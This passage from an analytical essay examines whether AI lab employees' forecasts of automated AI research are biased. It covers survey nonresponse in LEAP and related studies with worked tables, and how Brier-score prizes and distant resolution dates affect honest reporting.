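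Alexander replies that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. The survey is good evidence that companies didn't invent the concern, but we can learn little from it about timing, because a researcher can fear advanced AI without expecting it soon.

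The letter makes it unlikely that short timelines are merely promotion. It is much weaker evidence that the staff's dates are unbiased, because people could sign out of sincere worry, motivated belief or a wish for favourable rules. It also gives no date or operational definition, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. Someone who gives automated research a 10% chance by 2030 and someone who expects it next year could both agree that companies "could be close". OpenAI's supporting statement, which *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces, refers only to "some point in the future". The list of signatures also does not show what proportion of lab staff agree, because it leaves out everyone who declined or never saw the letter.

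### Who agrees to take part

Surveys and interviews have a similar problem. Most of the people whom researchers approach never answer.

| Study and group | People approached | People who took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and colleagues' interviews, all participants | 182 | 25 | 13.7% |
| LEAP, industry professionals | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| LEAP, computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
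| Economic-effects survey, all experts | 4,866 | 147 | 3.0% |

LEAP's figures here are below 76, the number of people in each of its final groups, because LEAP classifies people by how the institute first found them and leaves out some other sources, such as referrals.

Only 30 industry professionals completed the economic-effects survey, and Karger and colleagues kept 27 of them after checking that they met the entry criteria. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Lab staff who agree to that may be unusually interested in forecasting, unusually worried about AI's effects or less busy than their colleagues.

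Lab staff were especially hard to recruit for LEAP. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who responded. This means they were roughly 40% as likely as other experts to respond:

(8 ÷ 18) ÷ (92 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.40.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, were more than twice as likely as others to respond. Murphy and colleagues gave extra weight to underrepresented groups, and their main results barely changed. But weighting is reliable only if the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't. If the people who expect automation soonest are too busy to fill in surveys, giving extra weight to their less busy colleagues won't recover their views.

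To see how much this could matter, suppose researchers approach 1,000 lab staff and 1,000 academics and ask whether AI research will be automated by 2032.

| Invented case | Group | Share of whole group saying yes | Response rate among "yes" | Response rate among "no" | Share of respondents saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap appears | Lab staff | 50% | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| A gap appears | Academics | 50% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
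| A gap disappears | Lab staff | 70% | 3% | 7% | 50% |
| A gap disappears | Academics | 30% | 14% | 6% | 50% |

Selective response can create a gap of 50 percentage points between lab staff and academics who actually agree, for example if enthusiastic lab staff and sceptical academics are the most eager to respond. It can also completely hide a real gap of 40 points. In the hidden-gap case, 4.2% of lab staff and 8.4% of academics respond, which is close to LEAP's actual rates, so response rates like LEAP's can't rule out a hidden gap of this size.

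The example uses large differences in willingness to respond, and real ones may be smaller. Still, differences in who volunteered could partly explain why the interviews showed a split and LEAP didn't. Researchers could check by choosing a random subset of the people who declined, paying them enough to change their minds, and comparing their forecasts with those of the original volunteers.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

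Accuracy prizes are meant to stop forecasters from misreporting. They work best with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. LEAP scores probabilities with one such rule, the Brier score, on which lower is better.

A lab employee who privately gives an event a 30% chance might say 60% to make AI seem more urgent, or 5% to seem cautious.

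| Reported chance | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.2725 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The expected scores use the employee's real belief. For 60%, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30. More generally, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

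The forecaster can't change the first term on the right by misreporting. The second term is the penalty for dishonesty, which is zero only when *q* equals *p* and quadruples when the difference between them doubles.

A scoring rule can't correct motivated belief, because someone whose wishes or interests have led them to sincerely believe a probability is 60% will report 60%. The rule's effect also depends on how the organisers convert scores into prize money. Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for the top performers can reward extreme forecasts, since a forecaster who honestly reports 30% may score fairly well but will rarely win. The economic-effects survey didn't create this incentive, because it awarded prizes for the best written explanations.

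Distant dates weaken the incentive further. If a prize paid $1,000 multiplied by one minus the Brier score, a lab employee who believed 30% but reported 60% would lose $90 on average. If the question closes in 2040 and the employee discounts future money by 5% a year, that loss is worth about $45 today. If there is only an even chance that the organisers will still be around to pay, it falls to about $23. An employee who hopes to influence policy through the published median might gladly accept that loss.

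The institute may eventually score some distant forecasts against other panellists' answers, which would let it pay people much sooner. It didn't use this method in LEAP's first three surveys. Some versions reward people for predicting what another group will say. A lab employee who expected automated research in 2029, but knew that most other panellists expected it in the 2040s, could then earn more by giving the later date.
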